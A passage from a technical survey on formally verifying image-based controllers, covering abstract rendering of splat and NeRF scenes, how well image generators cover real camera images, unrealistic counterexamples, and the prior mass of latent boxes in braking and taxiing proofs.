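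On a test matrix, the bounds on the inverse were 1.22 wide with the determinant formula and 0.70 wide with the series, compared with 0.66 in samples. Thin blobs were still a problem, so Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on them and obtained visibly tighter bounds. Retraining this way means choosing the scene model partly for how easy it is to verify, as Katz and colleagues did when they chose a plain ReLU network for their generator.

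### Tightness, memory and time

Li and colleagues measure tightness as the distance between the lower and upper colour bounds of each pixel, with red, green and blue as coordinates, averaged over the image. At the largest possible value, √3 (about 1.73), the bounds allow every colour at every pixel. They compare the result with the spread of colours across randomly sampled poses. The table gives a selection of the results, with spatial distances in the units of each scene.

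| Scene | Blobs | Change of pose | Image size | Time | Mean gap of the bounds | Mean gap in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 along one axis, in 200 pieces | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.3 radians of yaw, in 60 pieces | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 in every direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
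| Airport | 878,217 | 0.001 radians about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The true gap lies between the two columns, because sampling misses extreme poses and the bounds include colours that no pose in the range produces. For the three largest scenes, the columns differ by more than a factor of ten, even though the camera hardly moves. In the pine-tree, bulldozer and garden runs, the largest gap for any pixel was 1.73, so the bounds allow at least one pixel to be any colour. Cutting the range of poses into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. With 100 pieces instead of 200, the pine-tree run took 48 minutes and had a mean gap of 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute much of the looseness to the repeated multiplications in the blending step.

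The abstract gives a maximum of 750,000 blobs, which matches the tree stump scene, although the airport scene has more. Comparing every pair of blobs would take too much memory at this size, so the program divides the image into tiles and processes the blobs in batches. For a 48 × 48 view of the pine trees, tiles of 4 × 4 pixels took 283 seconds and 2.2 GB of graphics memory, and tiles of 8 × 8 took 110 seconds and 14.9 GB.

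Li and colleagues also claim that their program is 2 to 14 times faster than the mesh method of Habeeb and colleagues and just as precise. Their measurements, on 49 × 49 images with camera movements of 0.01 to 0.03, support the claim about speed better than the one about precision. The speed-up ranges from 1.3 for one view of the pine trees to about 17 for one view of a scene called OSM. The mean gap was wider than the mesh method's in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the other. In one pine-tree view, at a movement of 0.02, it was 0.24 for splats and 0.05 for the mesh method. The largest gap at any single pixel was usually smaller with splats. The two programs also bound different models of each scene, since Li and colleagues trained their splats on pictures of the meshes. The clearest advantages of splats are that the camera can turn and that the scene can be made from photographs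 alone.

### Certifying networks on rendered scenes

In the follow-up, Ji and colleagues added a second kind of scene model and connected the abstract images to neural networks. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores a scene in a network that maps a point in space and a viewing direction to a colour and an opacity. To draw a pixel, the renderer evaluates the network at points along the line of sight and blends the results from front to back.

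The order of these points never changes, so the program can start at the farthest one and work forwards, replacing the colour so far by

a · c + (1 − a) · (colour so far)

at each point. Every opacity now enters in a single step instead of recurring in the term for each point behind it. With five points whose opacities were uncertain by 0.1, this gave bounds of 0.826 to 0.926, compared with 0.780 to 1.029 for the standard formula. Samples ranged from 0.831 to 0.922. The NeRF bounds were also tighter than the splat bounds in all nine camera tests. For a yaw of 0.1 radians around the toy bulldozer, the mean gap was 0.40 with the NeRF, 0.51 with splats and 0.22 in samples. (The abstract puts the over-approximation error at up to 3%, but most of the reported gaps exceed the sampled ones by more than that. It also mentions scenes with a million blobs, while the largest in the appendix has 617,371.)

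Ji and colleagues then used CROWN to pass the abstract images through three kinds of network. A classifier had to classify the object correctly while the camera circled it, a pose estimator had to find the object's position to within 20%, and a detector had to report the object with enough confidence. They cut each camera path into small pieces and tried to certify each piece separately. The table shows the results for splat scenes.

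| Task | Object | Pieces correct in samples | Pieces certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Aeroplane | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Classification | Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% |
| Pose estimation | Aeroplane | 52.4% | 23.3% |
| Pose estimation | Truck | 37.6% | 22.2% |
| Detection | Aeroplane | 81.5% | 51.4% |
| Detection | Truck | 47.2% | 42.4% |

When a piece looks correct in samples but is not certified, either the bounds are too loose or the network fails at a pose that nobody sampled. The successful certifications also depended on very small pieces. The circle around the aeroplane had 62,832 pieces, so at a distance of 40 m the camera moved only about 4 mm within each. The whole circle took 19 hours.

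None of these proofs covers a closed loop. Ji and colleagues describe their pipeline as open loop in the slides for the paper, and they leave controllers to future work. The airport scene suggests that loose bounds would be a bigger obstacle to verifying a closed loop than computing time. At 20 minutes per range of poses, the 16,384 cells of the taxiing grid would take about 5,500 hours, not much more than the 3,955 hours that Cai and colleagues spent on their two-step analysis. But the bounds in the airport run were already 20 times as wide as the sampled spread, even though the camera's position was fixed and the rotation covered only about a quarter of the headings in one taxiing cell.

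### Moving the parts of a picture

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) closes the loop for scenes simple enough to cut into flat layers. Each moving part of the picture becomes a layer with its own mask, which records the pixels the part covers. The state determines how each layer moves. In the Acrobot task, which has two linked arms, the picture of the upper arm rotates about a fixed point by the first joint angle. The picture of the lower arm rotates by the second joint angle and shifts with the end of the upper arm.

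DeepG, the tool that Yuan and colleagues compared with GCERT on rotated digits, bounds every pixel of each layer and mask by linear functions of the angles and shifts. The program then stacks the layers with the same kind of blending formula as in a splat scene, and CROWN propagates the bounds through this formula and the controller to get a range of actions. The ranges of actions and states together give a box that contains the next state. As in the original taxiing proof, combining the ranges ignores how the action depends on the state.

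Estornell and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At this size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. They show reachable sets for several steps that contain the sampled trajectories, but they don't report how many starting states they could prove safe. The sets loosened with every step, especially for the angle of Acrobot's lower arm. Acrobot's sets also loosened faster with 100 × 100 images than with smaller ones, though image size may not be the only reason, since each size had its own controller.

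The method suits simulated tasks, in which a program draws the picture from a few moving shapes. Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would also require a guarantee about the step from simulation to reality. As a car drives down a street, for example, everything in view changes outline and size, and parts of buildings appear that no layer contains.

### Pose ranges and latent boxes

Anyone who knows where the camera sits on the aircraft can work out which poses belong to a cell of the state grid, without having to decide whether to limit a latent variable to 0.8 or 0.01. Unlike a GAN, the renderer cannot suffer mode collapse. Li and colleagues prove that their bounds contain the rendered image for every pose in the range.

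This completeness applies only to the scene in the model, which is one place in one lighting condition. The blobs' colours include the sunlight and shadow in the photographs. AbstractSplat can also accept ranges for the blobs themselves, and Li and colleagues used this to vary the redness and transparency of two trees and shift them by 1 m. In NeRF scenes, Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of everything in view. These ranges are easy to interpret, but no simple range of colours moves a shadow across the runway as the sun moves. An engineer would need photographs from other times of day and a new proof for each scene, whereas Akinwande and colleagues needed only one proof for all solar altitudes.

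The scene model also differs from the place it represents, and Ji and colleagues say their analysis assumes an accurate reconstruction. They report reconstruction quality as a signal-to-noise ratio, which converts to a root-mean-square pixel error of about 0.03 for the pine trees, 0.04 for the aeroplane, 0.11 for the airport and 0.12 for the garden. The taxiing generator had an error of 0.04 on its own, much smaller images, so using explicit geometry doesn't ensure a more faithful picture.

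The geometry can also be wrong. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (Zieliński, Vykysalý et al., 2026) compared reconstructions of 19 tabletop scenes with laser scans of the objects. With standard splatting, the centres of the blobs were on average 5.2 mm from the true surface, and only 40% were within 2 mm. The error for Nerfacto, a NeRF method, averaged 3.8 mm. Such errors may be barely visible from the viewpoints of the original photographs, because training fits the colours there. But a blob at the wrong depth shifts by the wrong amount when the camera moves, and a proof over a range of poses includes viewpoints that no photograph covers.

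Widening the bounds on each pixel would be one way to allow for reconstruction error. *QuantileGS* bounds the colour errors of splat renderings from new viewpoints using conformal prediction, the statistical method that Geng and colleagues applied to trajectories. It uses these bounds to choose new photographs, remove unneeded blobs and track the camera, not for verification. Adding these error bounds to an abstract image would replace the proof with a statistical guarantee, and the wider intervals would make the property harder to prove.

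The intervals already include many images that no pose produces, because Ji and colleagues bound each pixel independently. Suppose a white line one pixel wide can fall on any of three dark pixels as the camera shifts. Each pixel then ranges from 0 to 1, so the abstract image includes a picture with three white pixels and one with no line. A controller that follows the line may steer in any direction when the line is missing, and the verifier has to allow for that. Using smaller ranges of poses reduces the problem but requires more runs. Another option is to pass the controller the linear bounds that relate each pixel to the pose, as Estornell and colleagues do for their layers. Li and colleagues plan to represent the links between pixels.

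## How much of the real image set the generators cover

Almost no real image exactly matches one that a generator can produce. The taxiing generator takes two state variables and two latent variables as inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. The simulator's own images of the runway, in fixed weather and light, depend on the aircraft's two state variables and its position along the runway, so they form a surface of at most three dimensions. Two surfaces usually miss each other when their dimensions add up to less than the dimension of the space, as two thin wires in a room do. Here the dimensions add up to at most seven, far less than 128, so the two surfaces of images should miss each other almost everywhere, even after very good training.

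Sensor noise moves real images farther from the surface formed by the generator's images. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every pixel shifts a 128-pixel image by about 0.02 × √128 = 0.23, almost entirely perpendicular to that surface.

This is why any figure for recall needs a tolerance r. The dimensions alone do not rule out a small tolerance, because a four-dimensional surface can fold back and forth to pass close to every real image, as a long enough thread can pass close to every point in a room. But a small network can fold its surface only a limited number of times, and two latent variables are few if clouds, shadows, wet patches and worn paint all vary independently.

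### The distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues measure recall by looking for the closest match to each image. For an image oᵢ taken in state sᵢ, they compute

dᵢ = min ‖oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖ over all z in the latent box,

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The recall at tolerance r is the share of images with dᵢ ≤ r, and they plot it for a range of values of r instead of choosing one. Changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, although the actual errors usually spread over the whole picture.

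This search keeps the state fixed, so a perfect picture of the runway from the wrong position doesn't count as a match. This is slightly stricter than the proof requires, because the proof for each cell also covers images from neighbouring states in that cell.

A neural network verifier finds the minimum distance with the same branch-and-bound search that bounds the steering angle, so the result includes a proven lower limit.

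Gradient search, which starts at some z and moves in whatever direction reduces the distance, can stop before it reaches the smallest distance. Suppose a picture is a row of five pixels, one white and four black. Changing z slides the white spot from left to right, so that it fades out of one pixel as it fades into the next. The real picture has the spot in the fourth pixel, and the search starts with it in the first. Sliding the spot halfway to the second pixel reduces the distance from 1.41 to 1.22, because two half-bright pixels add less squared error than one bright pixel. Sliding it further increases the distance again, so the search stops there, even though the distance would be 0 with the spot in the fourth pixel.

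The 1.22 from gradient search is still a valid upper bound on the minimum, so gradient search can show that a generator covers an image, but only a verified minimum can show that it doesn't. Verified minima also make comparisons between generators fair, because a poor search can't make one look worse. With only two latent variables, a fine grid of points would probably give nearly the same result, but with eight, as in the proofs about fog and shear, a grid with 100 points per variable would require 10¹⁶ images.

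Katz and colleagues trained two small generators, one to copy the convolutional generator and one against a discriminator. The first had smaller distances, in a narrower range, than the second. Its worst match, for a state near the boundary of the state space, had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The second generator's worst match lacked large parts of the centreline dashes, which is consistent with the mode collapse visible in its images.

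A later measurement by Akinwande and colleagues gives an idea of the typical distance. With both latent variables at zero, the copied generator's root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 0.0407 per pixel, which corresponds to a distance of 0.0407 × √128 = 0.46. The nearest generated image can only be closer. Even a recall of 100% at r = 0.5 would not show that the controller treats the real images like the generated ones, because smaller disturbances drove the aircraft off the taxiway in Julian and colleagues' stress tests. Those disturbances changed each pixel by at most 0.028, a distance of no more than 0.32. They were worst-case disturbances, though, and an ordinary modelling error of the same size would rarely be as harmful.

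The distances may also be smaller than they would be for new images, because Katz and colleagues computed them for the same 10,000 images they had used for training. This effect is probably small. When Akinwande and colleagues retrained the convolutional generator without the test images, its error on them was almost the same as that of the released network, which had learned from them indirectly.

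The larger problem is that a test on these images can't detect whether the generator misses conditions that don't appear in the 200-metre stretch. For example, a generator that can't draw evening shadows loses no recall if no test image contains them. Katz and colleagues say that their measure assumes the training images are representative of the images the controller will receive. Their stretch starts about 300 metres down the runway, so they could easily have made the test harder with images from the first 300 metres.

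### Recall from samples in a feature space

Researchers who build image generators usually estimate precision and recall from samples. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) run 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, and use the activations of one of its last layers as each image's feature vector. They draw a sphere around each generated vector that reaches to the third-nearest other generated vector. Together, these spheres approximate the range of images the generator can produce. Recall is the share of real vectors that lie inside at least one of them. Precision is the share of generated vectors that lie inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the real vectors.

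This method doesn't require choosing r, because the spheres are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. It still requires choosing the number of neighbours, and using more than three raises both scores. In a test with the face generator StyleGAN, progressively restricting the latent variables to the centre of their range raised precision and reduced recall to zero. Narrowing a latent box before a proof involves the same trade-off between precision and recall.

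The spheres can be far too large. *Rarity Score* (2022) points out that one isolated generated image can inflate the estimated set, and *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a generator outputs only two images, copies of the two training images that are farthest apart. With one neighbour per sphere, each sphere reaches the other image and so contains the whole training set. Precision is 1, and recall on new images is likely to be 1 too. A taxiing generator that produced only one view from each edge of the runway could get a perfect score this way.

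Coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this by drawing the spheres around the real images and counting how many contain a generated one. But *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that a few generated images in a crowded region can lie inside many real spheres. The method in *CADMA* (2026) therefore pairs real and generated images one to one. If ten real images lie close together with one generated image among them, Coverage can count all ten, while the pairing counts only one. In tests with a known reference value, the average error was 0.213 for the 2019 recall, 0.209 for Coverage, 0.035 for the 2025 clipped version of Coverage, and 0.027 for the pairing.

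These tests reward generators for matching how often each kind of real image occurs, which isn't necessary for a proof. In one test, the researchers gradually moved generated samples from six clusters into a seventh, and the reference value fell as they did so, even though each of the six clusters kept some samples until the end. For a proof, those clusters remain covered, because a verifier checks every image in the latent box, including those that random sampling would hardly ever draw. Since a proof depends on whether the generator can produce an image at all, the full precision-recall curves that *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) prefers to single numbers are of little use here, because they also describe differences in frequency.

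Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such recall measures on simple artificial data. Of 30 pass criteria, the 2019 recall measure met nine, and no measure met more than 13. They conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another generator. A safety argument needs that absolute judgment. All the measures also had trouble when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but agreed in many others, because distances add up over all dimensions and the large difference in one has little effect on the total.

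These measures have two further problems specific to verification. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose their image features partly because the features place less emphasis on exact spatial arrangement. This helps when comparing photographs of dogs, but a steering network depends on exactly where the centreline is. The measures also pool images from all states, so a generator that produced the right images for the wrong states could still get full recall.

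### Small errors that matter and large errors that do not

An invented example with a very simple controller shows how the measures can disagree. Take a picture of 8 × 16 pixels in which the road has brightness 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel of 0.9 that shows a centreline dash. The 16 columns stand for sideways positions x from −7.5 m to 7.5 m, one metre apart, and the controller estimates the aircraft's position as

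p̂ = (sum of x · brightness over all pixels) / 0.4.

The positions add up to zero, so the uniform grey of the road cancels. The dash is in the fourth row of the 1.5 m column, so p̂ = 1.5 m. With the constant from the taxiing study's steering rule, the aircraft steers 0.74 × 1.5 = 1.1° back towards the centreline.

The table compares this picture with three altered versions. The structural similarity (SSIM) calculation uses the same 7 × 7 pixel windows and constants that Akinwande and colleagues used.

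| Alteration | Distance | RMSE | SSIM | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dash is missing | 0.40 | 0.035 | 0.45 | 0° instead of 1.1° |
| Every pixel is brighter by 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.100 | 0.98 | Unchanged |
| Chessboard pattern, alternately 0.1 brighter and darker | 1.13 | 0.100 | 0.35 | Unchanged |

The missing dash is the only alteration that affects the steering, and it has the smallest pixel error. Its RMSE of 0.035 is below the 0.0407 of the generator in the taxiing proof, so a generator with that average error could still omit a marking from every image. The error would be the same if the paint had worn off the real runway and the generator still drew it. A proof could then show that the aircraft always returns to the centre, even though the real controller would no longer steer at all.

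SSIM handles the first two alterations correctly because it compares patterns and is not very sensitive to brightness. But its score is lowest for the chessboard, which this controller ignores. Feature distances would depend on what the classifier had learned from photographs. Moving the dash from 1.5 m on one side to 1.5 m on the other would make the controller steer the wrong way, but it might hardly change features that depend little on position.

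The action error, the difference between the controller's actions on the real and the generated image, gives the right answer in all three rows. It can diverge from pixel error in practice, as it did when Geng and colleagues varied the weight of the action term in their world model's training. On MountainCar, the large drop in action error came with a slight rise in mean squared pixel error, from 0.0023 to 0.0027. On CartPole, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 100 made the pixel error more than eight times as large, but the action error fell slightly, from 0.013 to 0.010.

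A low action error is weak evidence about other controllers, though, because training fitted the world model to this one. Katz and colleagues made a similar comparison without training their generator for it. The errors in their perception network's estimates of position and heading were distributed similarly on real and generated images.

For a proof with latent variables, a more informative test would be to run the controller on real images and count how often its action falls within the bounds the verifier has already computed for the right cell. An action outside the bounds would show that the generator had missed something relevant to the controller, while one inside them would be weaker evidence of coverage, especially if the bounds are loose.

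### One latent value or the whole box

Most of the later studies compare each real image with a generated image at a fixed or random latent value. This measures the accuracy of a single prediction, and can give a better score to the model with worse coverage. Suppose that in a given state, half of the real images show the dash from the example above and half show a gap. A generator whose latent variable switches the dash on and off covers both kinds exactly. If the centre of its latent range gives the gap, its RMSE there is 0.025. A model without latent variables that always draws a faint dash, halfway between the two, has a lower RMSE of 0.018 even though it matches neither kind of image.

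The error at any one latent value in the latent box is an upper bound on the distance from the real image to the nearest generated image. A small error therefore shows that the generator covers the real image to within that error. A large error usually doesn't show that the generator misses the image, because another latent value might fit better.

The grey braking proofs are an exception because they keep every latent variable within 0.01 of zero, where the image can hardly differ much from the one at the centre. Over 1,024 pixels, the generator's RMSE of 0.186 at the centre corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 6, which is equivalent to turning 35 pixels from black to white. Even allowing for possible differences between the training and test scenes, the images in those proofs seem far from the test images.

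The following table lists what each study compared and which latent values its proofs cover. In all the studies of controllers, the "real" images come from a simulator.

| Study | Measure | Real images | Latent values in the comparison | Latent values in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, altered photographs | Pixel error of the closest image found | Test pairs of clean and altered pictures | Best point found in the learned set | Smaller radii than the full set |
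| Parameshwaran and Wang, steering | None reported; they aim for a steering difference of about 1% | – | – | Regions around labelled latent points |
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | Distance to the nearest generated image, with a verified minimum | The 10,000 training images | The whole latent box | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, grey braking | RMSE and SSIM, measured later by Akinwande and colleagues | 2,487 images from new simulated drives | Centre of the range | −0.01 to 0.01 |
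| Geng and colleagues, four control tasks | Pixel error, action error and deviation of trajectories | Held-out images, and runs from 20 starting states | None for the world model; eight random draws for the cGAN | None for the world model |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour braking | RMSE and SSIM | The same 2,487 images, in colour | The sun altitude recorded with each image | 0° to 90° |
| Ji and colleagues, rendered scenes | Signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstruction | Pictures of the same scene | None | None, apart from tests with varied colours |

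## Unrealistic counterexamples and vacuous guarantees

The taxiing proof covers 80% of the range of each latent variable, while the braking proofs cover only values within 0.01 of zero. A proof over a latent box also holds for every smaller box inside it, so widening a box can introduce counterexamples but cannot remove them. If the wider box includes images that no camera would deliver, the new counterexamples may be spurious. A proof over a very narrow box may be a vacuous guarantee, which is true but covers images too few or too unlike real ones to be informative about the real system.

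### Counterexamples with and without a generator

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) measured how much a generator improves counterexamples. They placed a VAE's decoder or a GAN's generator in front of the network and let each latent variable range from −c to c, so every counterexample was an image the generator could produce.

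They first tried this on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. One of the 20 properties requires the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels a picture a sneaker. The decoder had two latent variables and only 24 hidden neurons, and c was 3. They scored each counterexample's realism by reconstructing it 100 times with a second, larger VAE and averaging the structural similarity between the counterexample and its reconstructions. A VAE is better at reconstructing images that resemble its training images, so noise gets a low score.

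The median score was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. Many of the counterexamples found without the decoder looked like random noise, while most of those found with it looked somewhat like clothing, and some were clearly identifiable.

The other network, DroNet, steers a drone from images of 200 × 200 pixels. Without a generator, a search program found counterexamples to all ten properties in each of five runs. It found 28 counterexamples with a VAE and nine with a GAN. Toledo and colleagues compare groups of counterexamples rather than matched pairs, so they don't report what share improved. For the drone, however, the groups' scores don't overlap, since the lowest score with a generator was 0.42 and the highest without one was 0.11.

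The score is questionable, though, because the clothing counterexamples from the 24-neuron decoder tended to score higher than the median real test picture. This suggests that simple, smooth pictures score well whether or not they are realistic. Toledo and colleagues also argue that when a property fails only without the decoder, the counterexamples are probably invalid. They may be right, but a decoder with two latent variables may also be unable to produce a real picture that breaks the property.

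A wider latent box did not always make the counterexamples less realistic. With a decoder that had eight latent variables, the median score fell from 0.80 at c = 0.25 to 0.68 at c = 1.25, then rose above 0.75 at c = 4. Wide boxes are still suspect. At c = 3, a corner of the eight-dimensional box is 8.5 from the centre, while a typical random draw is about 2.7 away. Training rarely reaches the corners, so nothing ensures that the decoder produces sensible images there.

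### What people see in the generated images

People can judge such images more directly. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 assessors to judge images from five programs that generate test cases for classifiers. Two of the programs, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, alter values inside a generative model to find images that the classifier gets wrong, so their output resembles a verifier's counterexamples more closely than random samples do.

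Each search started from an image of a digit 5 or a pizza. Two people then said what each image showed, or that it showed nothing the classifier was meant to recognise. The percentages below exclude images on which they disagreed.

| Images | Program | Valid according to people | Valid images that still show the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Sinvad | 100% | 58% |
| Handwritten digits | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% |
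| House numbers | Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% |
| Photographs of objects | Sinvad | 60% | 83% |
| Photographs of objects | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% |

The photograph results come from only 20 images per program, and the assessors agreed on just ten of Sinvad's.

Sinvad's generated house numbers mostly looked like real ones, but in 91% of the valid images the 5 had become another digit. The program counted these images as failures because the classifier no longer labelled them "5", although the new label may have been right. The same mismatch can occur when testing a controller, where the state takes the place of the label. If the aircraft is left of the centreline but the generator draws the runway as seen from the right, a controller that responds correctly to the image will steer left, away from the centreline.

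Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, which use a VAE's reconstructions to decide whether an image is valid. Over all five programs, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. But both validators accepted all 26 images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations that people rejected. A VAE trained on varied photographs learns small features from which it can rebuild almost any image, including a meaningless patchwork. The realism score of Toledo and colleagues also relies on a VAE, so it may miss the same faults.

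Their definition of validity is also too loose for a proof about a camera, because a person may recognise a dog in a picture that no camera could have taken. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2025) compares newer generative models by the same two criteria, validity and label preservation.

### Images between separate groups

Some unrealistic images are unavoidable when the real ones fall into separate groups. Suppose a road sign has an arrow that points either left or right, and the latent box contains one point that generates the left arrow and another that generates the right. The box also contains the straight line between these points. Because the generator is continuous, the image changes gradually along that line, passing through images that match neither sign.

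If the two groups of real images are at least δ apart, some picture on the line is at least δ/2 from both. The pictures start out closer to one group and end up closer to the other, so at some point the two distances are equal. Their sum is always at least δ, so at that point each is at least δ/2. If the left arrow is the two-pixel picture (1, 0) and the right arrow is (0, 1), then δ is about 1.41, and some generated picture is at least about 0.71 from both. One such picture is (0.5, 0.5), which has half an arrowhead on each side.

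This can make a property impossible to prove for any controller. Suppose an obstacle is behind the sign, so the controller must always steer at least 5° to the side the arrow shows. The controller is also continuous, so if it steers 5° left at one end of the line and 5° right at the other, it must steer straight ahead somewhere in between. The verifier then correctly reports a violation, even if the controller handles every real sign perfectly.

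Random sampling may not reveal the problem. If the generator switches between the arrows within 1% of the latent range, 99% of the samples look right, but the verifier also checks the remaining 1%. Toledo and colleagues suspect that larger latent spaces produce counterexamples that are more varied and sometimes farther from the real data, such as a sandal that appears printed on a shirt.

The usual fix would be to give each group its own latent box and verify each box separately. But every binary factor doubles the number of boxes, and someone has to know which groups exist.

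### Light that changes at every step

Images that are each realistic can still form an impossible sequence. In the closed-loop proofs, each step has its own latent variables, which may take any values in the box. The braking controller receives an image every 0.05 s, so a failing run may need light that changes 20 times a second. The colour braking proof of Akinwande and colleagues lets the sun jump between the horizon and the zenith from one image to the next, while the real sun's altitude changes by at most about 0.0002° in that time.

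This freedom weakens a counterexample, because the light may not be steady in the sequence that causes the crash. A proof still holds, since the verifier also checks the sequences with steady light.

An invented controller that overcorrects shows how large the difference can be. Let s be the distance from the centreline in metres, with

s′ = −0.9s + z,

where z, between −1 and 1, is the shift that the light causes. With z fixed at 1, a vehicle that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 0.1, then 0.91, and always stays between 0 and 1. If z alternates between 1 and −1, every shift pushes the vehicle farther out on the side it has just crossed to. It is more than 5 m from the centreline after seven steps and approaches 10 m. If the road is 5 m wide on each side, the verifier reports a failure that steady light cannot cause.

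The system s′ = 0.9s + z doesn't overcorrect, so its worst sequence is constant light. Holding z = 1 also pushes the vehicle towards 10 m, while alternating light moves it much less. The braking car may be more like this second system. If one kind of light makes the obstacle look farther away at every distance, the worst case is constant light of that kind, so allowing flicker changes the result little.

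Holding the latent variables fixed is easy within a few joined steps. If all three steps in Cai and colleagues' braking analysis shared the same four latent variables, the analysis would need six inputs instead of 14. This becomes difficult when the program converts the result back to cells, because a cell records the car's distance and speed but not the light under which the car reached them. To keep the light fixed for a whole run, the grid would need the latent variables as additional state components.

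Dividing each of the four latent variables into ten parts gives 10,000 times as many cells. If the time per cell stayed the same, the three-step analysis at 10 Hz would take about 430 years on one machine instead of 374 hours. Dividing a single physical latent variable takes much less computation. For example, dividing the sun's altitude into nine ranges of 10° and verifying each separately takes nine times as many runs, and each run should be easier because it covers fewer images. The sun's altitude could still jump, but only within its 10° range.

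Fixed latent variables can also exclude real image sequences. The centreline dashes should move in the picture as the aircraft taxis forward, so a proof with fixed latent variables would not cover ordinary taxiing. Limiting how fast the latent variables may change would be more realistic, but it needs the same larger grid. Cai and colleagues mention video generators as future work. Such a generator could learn which images plausibly follow one another, but the verifier would have to track any state the generator carries over from earlier images.

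### Checking a reported failure

Some failures don't depend on the images. Akinwande and colleagues falsified 3,498 braking cells with colour images. Roughly 3,300 of those cells contain states from which even full braking comes too late, so only about 200 verdicts depend on the images the world model generated.

An engineer can check these counterexamples without the generator by starting the simulator in the state where the failure begins and running the controller on the simulator's own images. A crash confirms the failure for the simulated camera, however bad the generator is. If there is no crash, the counterexample could still be real, because the simulator may not have produced the kind of image that caused the failure. A major advantage of physical latent variables is that the engineer can set up the scene from a value such as a solar altitude of 12°, which isn't possible with an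 ordinary latent value such as 0.63.

Katz and colleagues compared runs that used simulator images with runs that used generated images, from nine starting positions. The trajectories looked similar, but the aircraft stayed on the runway in every run, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about failures.

A GAN's discriminator can also help, because an engineer could look first at the counterexamples it scores highest. But the discriminator learned to recognise the faults of one generator during training, and it may overlook other faults. Removing low-scoring images before a proof would be riskier, because the guarantee would not cover any realistic images removed by mistake, whereas wrongly rejecting a counterexample only delays a repair.

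Human checks have a similar weakness for controllers. A person can see that a picture shows no runway, but would be unlikely to notice that the runway is rotated 2° too far. Even for cropped house numbers, pairs of assessors in the study by Riccio and Tonella agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images, depending on the program.

### How much of the prior the box holds

The distribution from which a generator's latent variables are drawn in training is called the prior. The share of random draws that land inside the latent box, its prior mass, is a simple first measure of what a proof covers. In the braking system, the architecture tables of Cai and colleagues give all four latent variables a standard normal prior. The probability that one of them lies within 0.01 of zero is 0.00798, so the probability for all four is

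0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about four in a billion. In the taxiing system, the prior is uniform, so the prior mass is simply the box's 64% share of the area.

| Study | Latent variables and prior | Latent box | Prior mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues, clothing | 2, normal | ±3 | 99.5% |
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | 2, uniform | ±0.8 | 64% |
| Geng and colleagues, cGAN for braking | 2, normal | ±0.05 | 0.16% |
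| Wu and colleagues, fog at radius 0.5 | 8, normal | ±0.5 | 0.05% |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | 4, normal | ±0.01 | 0.0000004% |

These figures are for single images. If the taxiing generator drew new latent values from the prior every second, only about one run in 1,260 would stay inside the box for 16 seconds, because 0.64¹⁶ is about 0.0008.

The box's prior mass is a lower bound on the share of the generator's random output that the proof covers, but it doesn't directly measure the variety of the images. The proof may cover a larger share, because latent points outside the box can give the same images as points inside it. In the extreme case, a generator ignores its latent variables and draws one picture for each state, so a box of ±0.01, or even a single point, covers everything it can draw. The prior mass and the share covered are guaranteed to be equal only for a one-to-one generator,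 such as the flow of Abu Zaid and colleagues.

A small box can also contain very different images if the generator's output changes steeply there. The images might switch from an empty road to a shadowed one between z = −0.01 and z = 0.01. If the output changes at a steady rate instead, moving a latent variable from zero to the edge of this box has a hundredth of the effect of moving it by one standard deviation. If one standard deviation brightens a pixel by 50 of 256 levels, moving to the edge of the box brightens it by half a level.

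If the braking generator behaves like this, as it probably does, the proofs cover little more than one picture for each distance. They then resemble the noise-ball proofs that generators were supposed to replace, except that they account for how the picture changes as the obstacle comes closer and the car slows down. They still prove something about the controller, but they provide almost no evidence about other vehicles, weather or light. Cai and colleagues say that verifying wider latent ranges needs better tools.

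A small prior mass can be intentional. Abu Zaid and colleagues also describe verifying a classifier on unusual images in the far tail of the data distribution, where there are usually no samples, to check that it isn't overconfident there.

### Proofs that pass too easily

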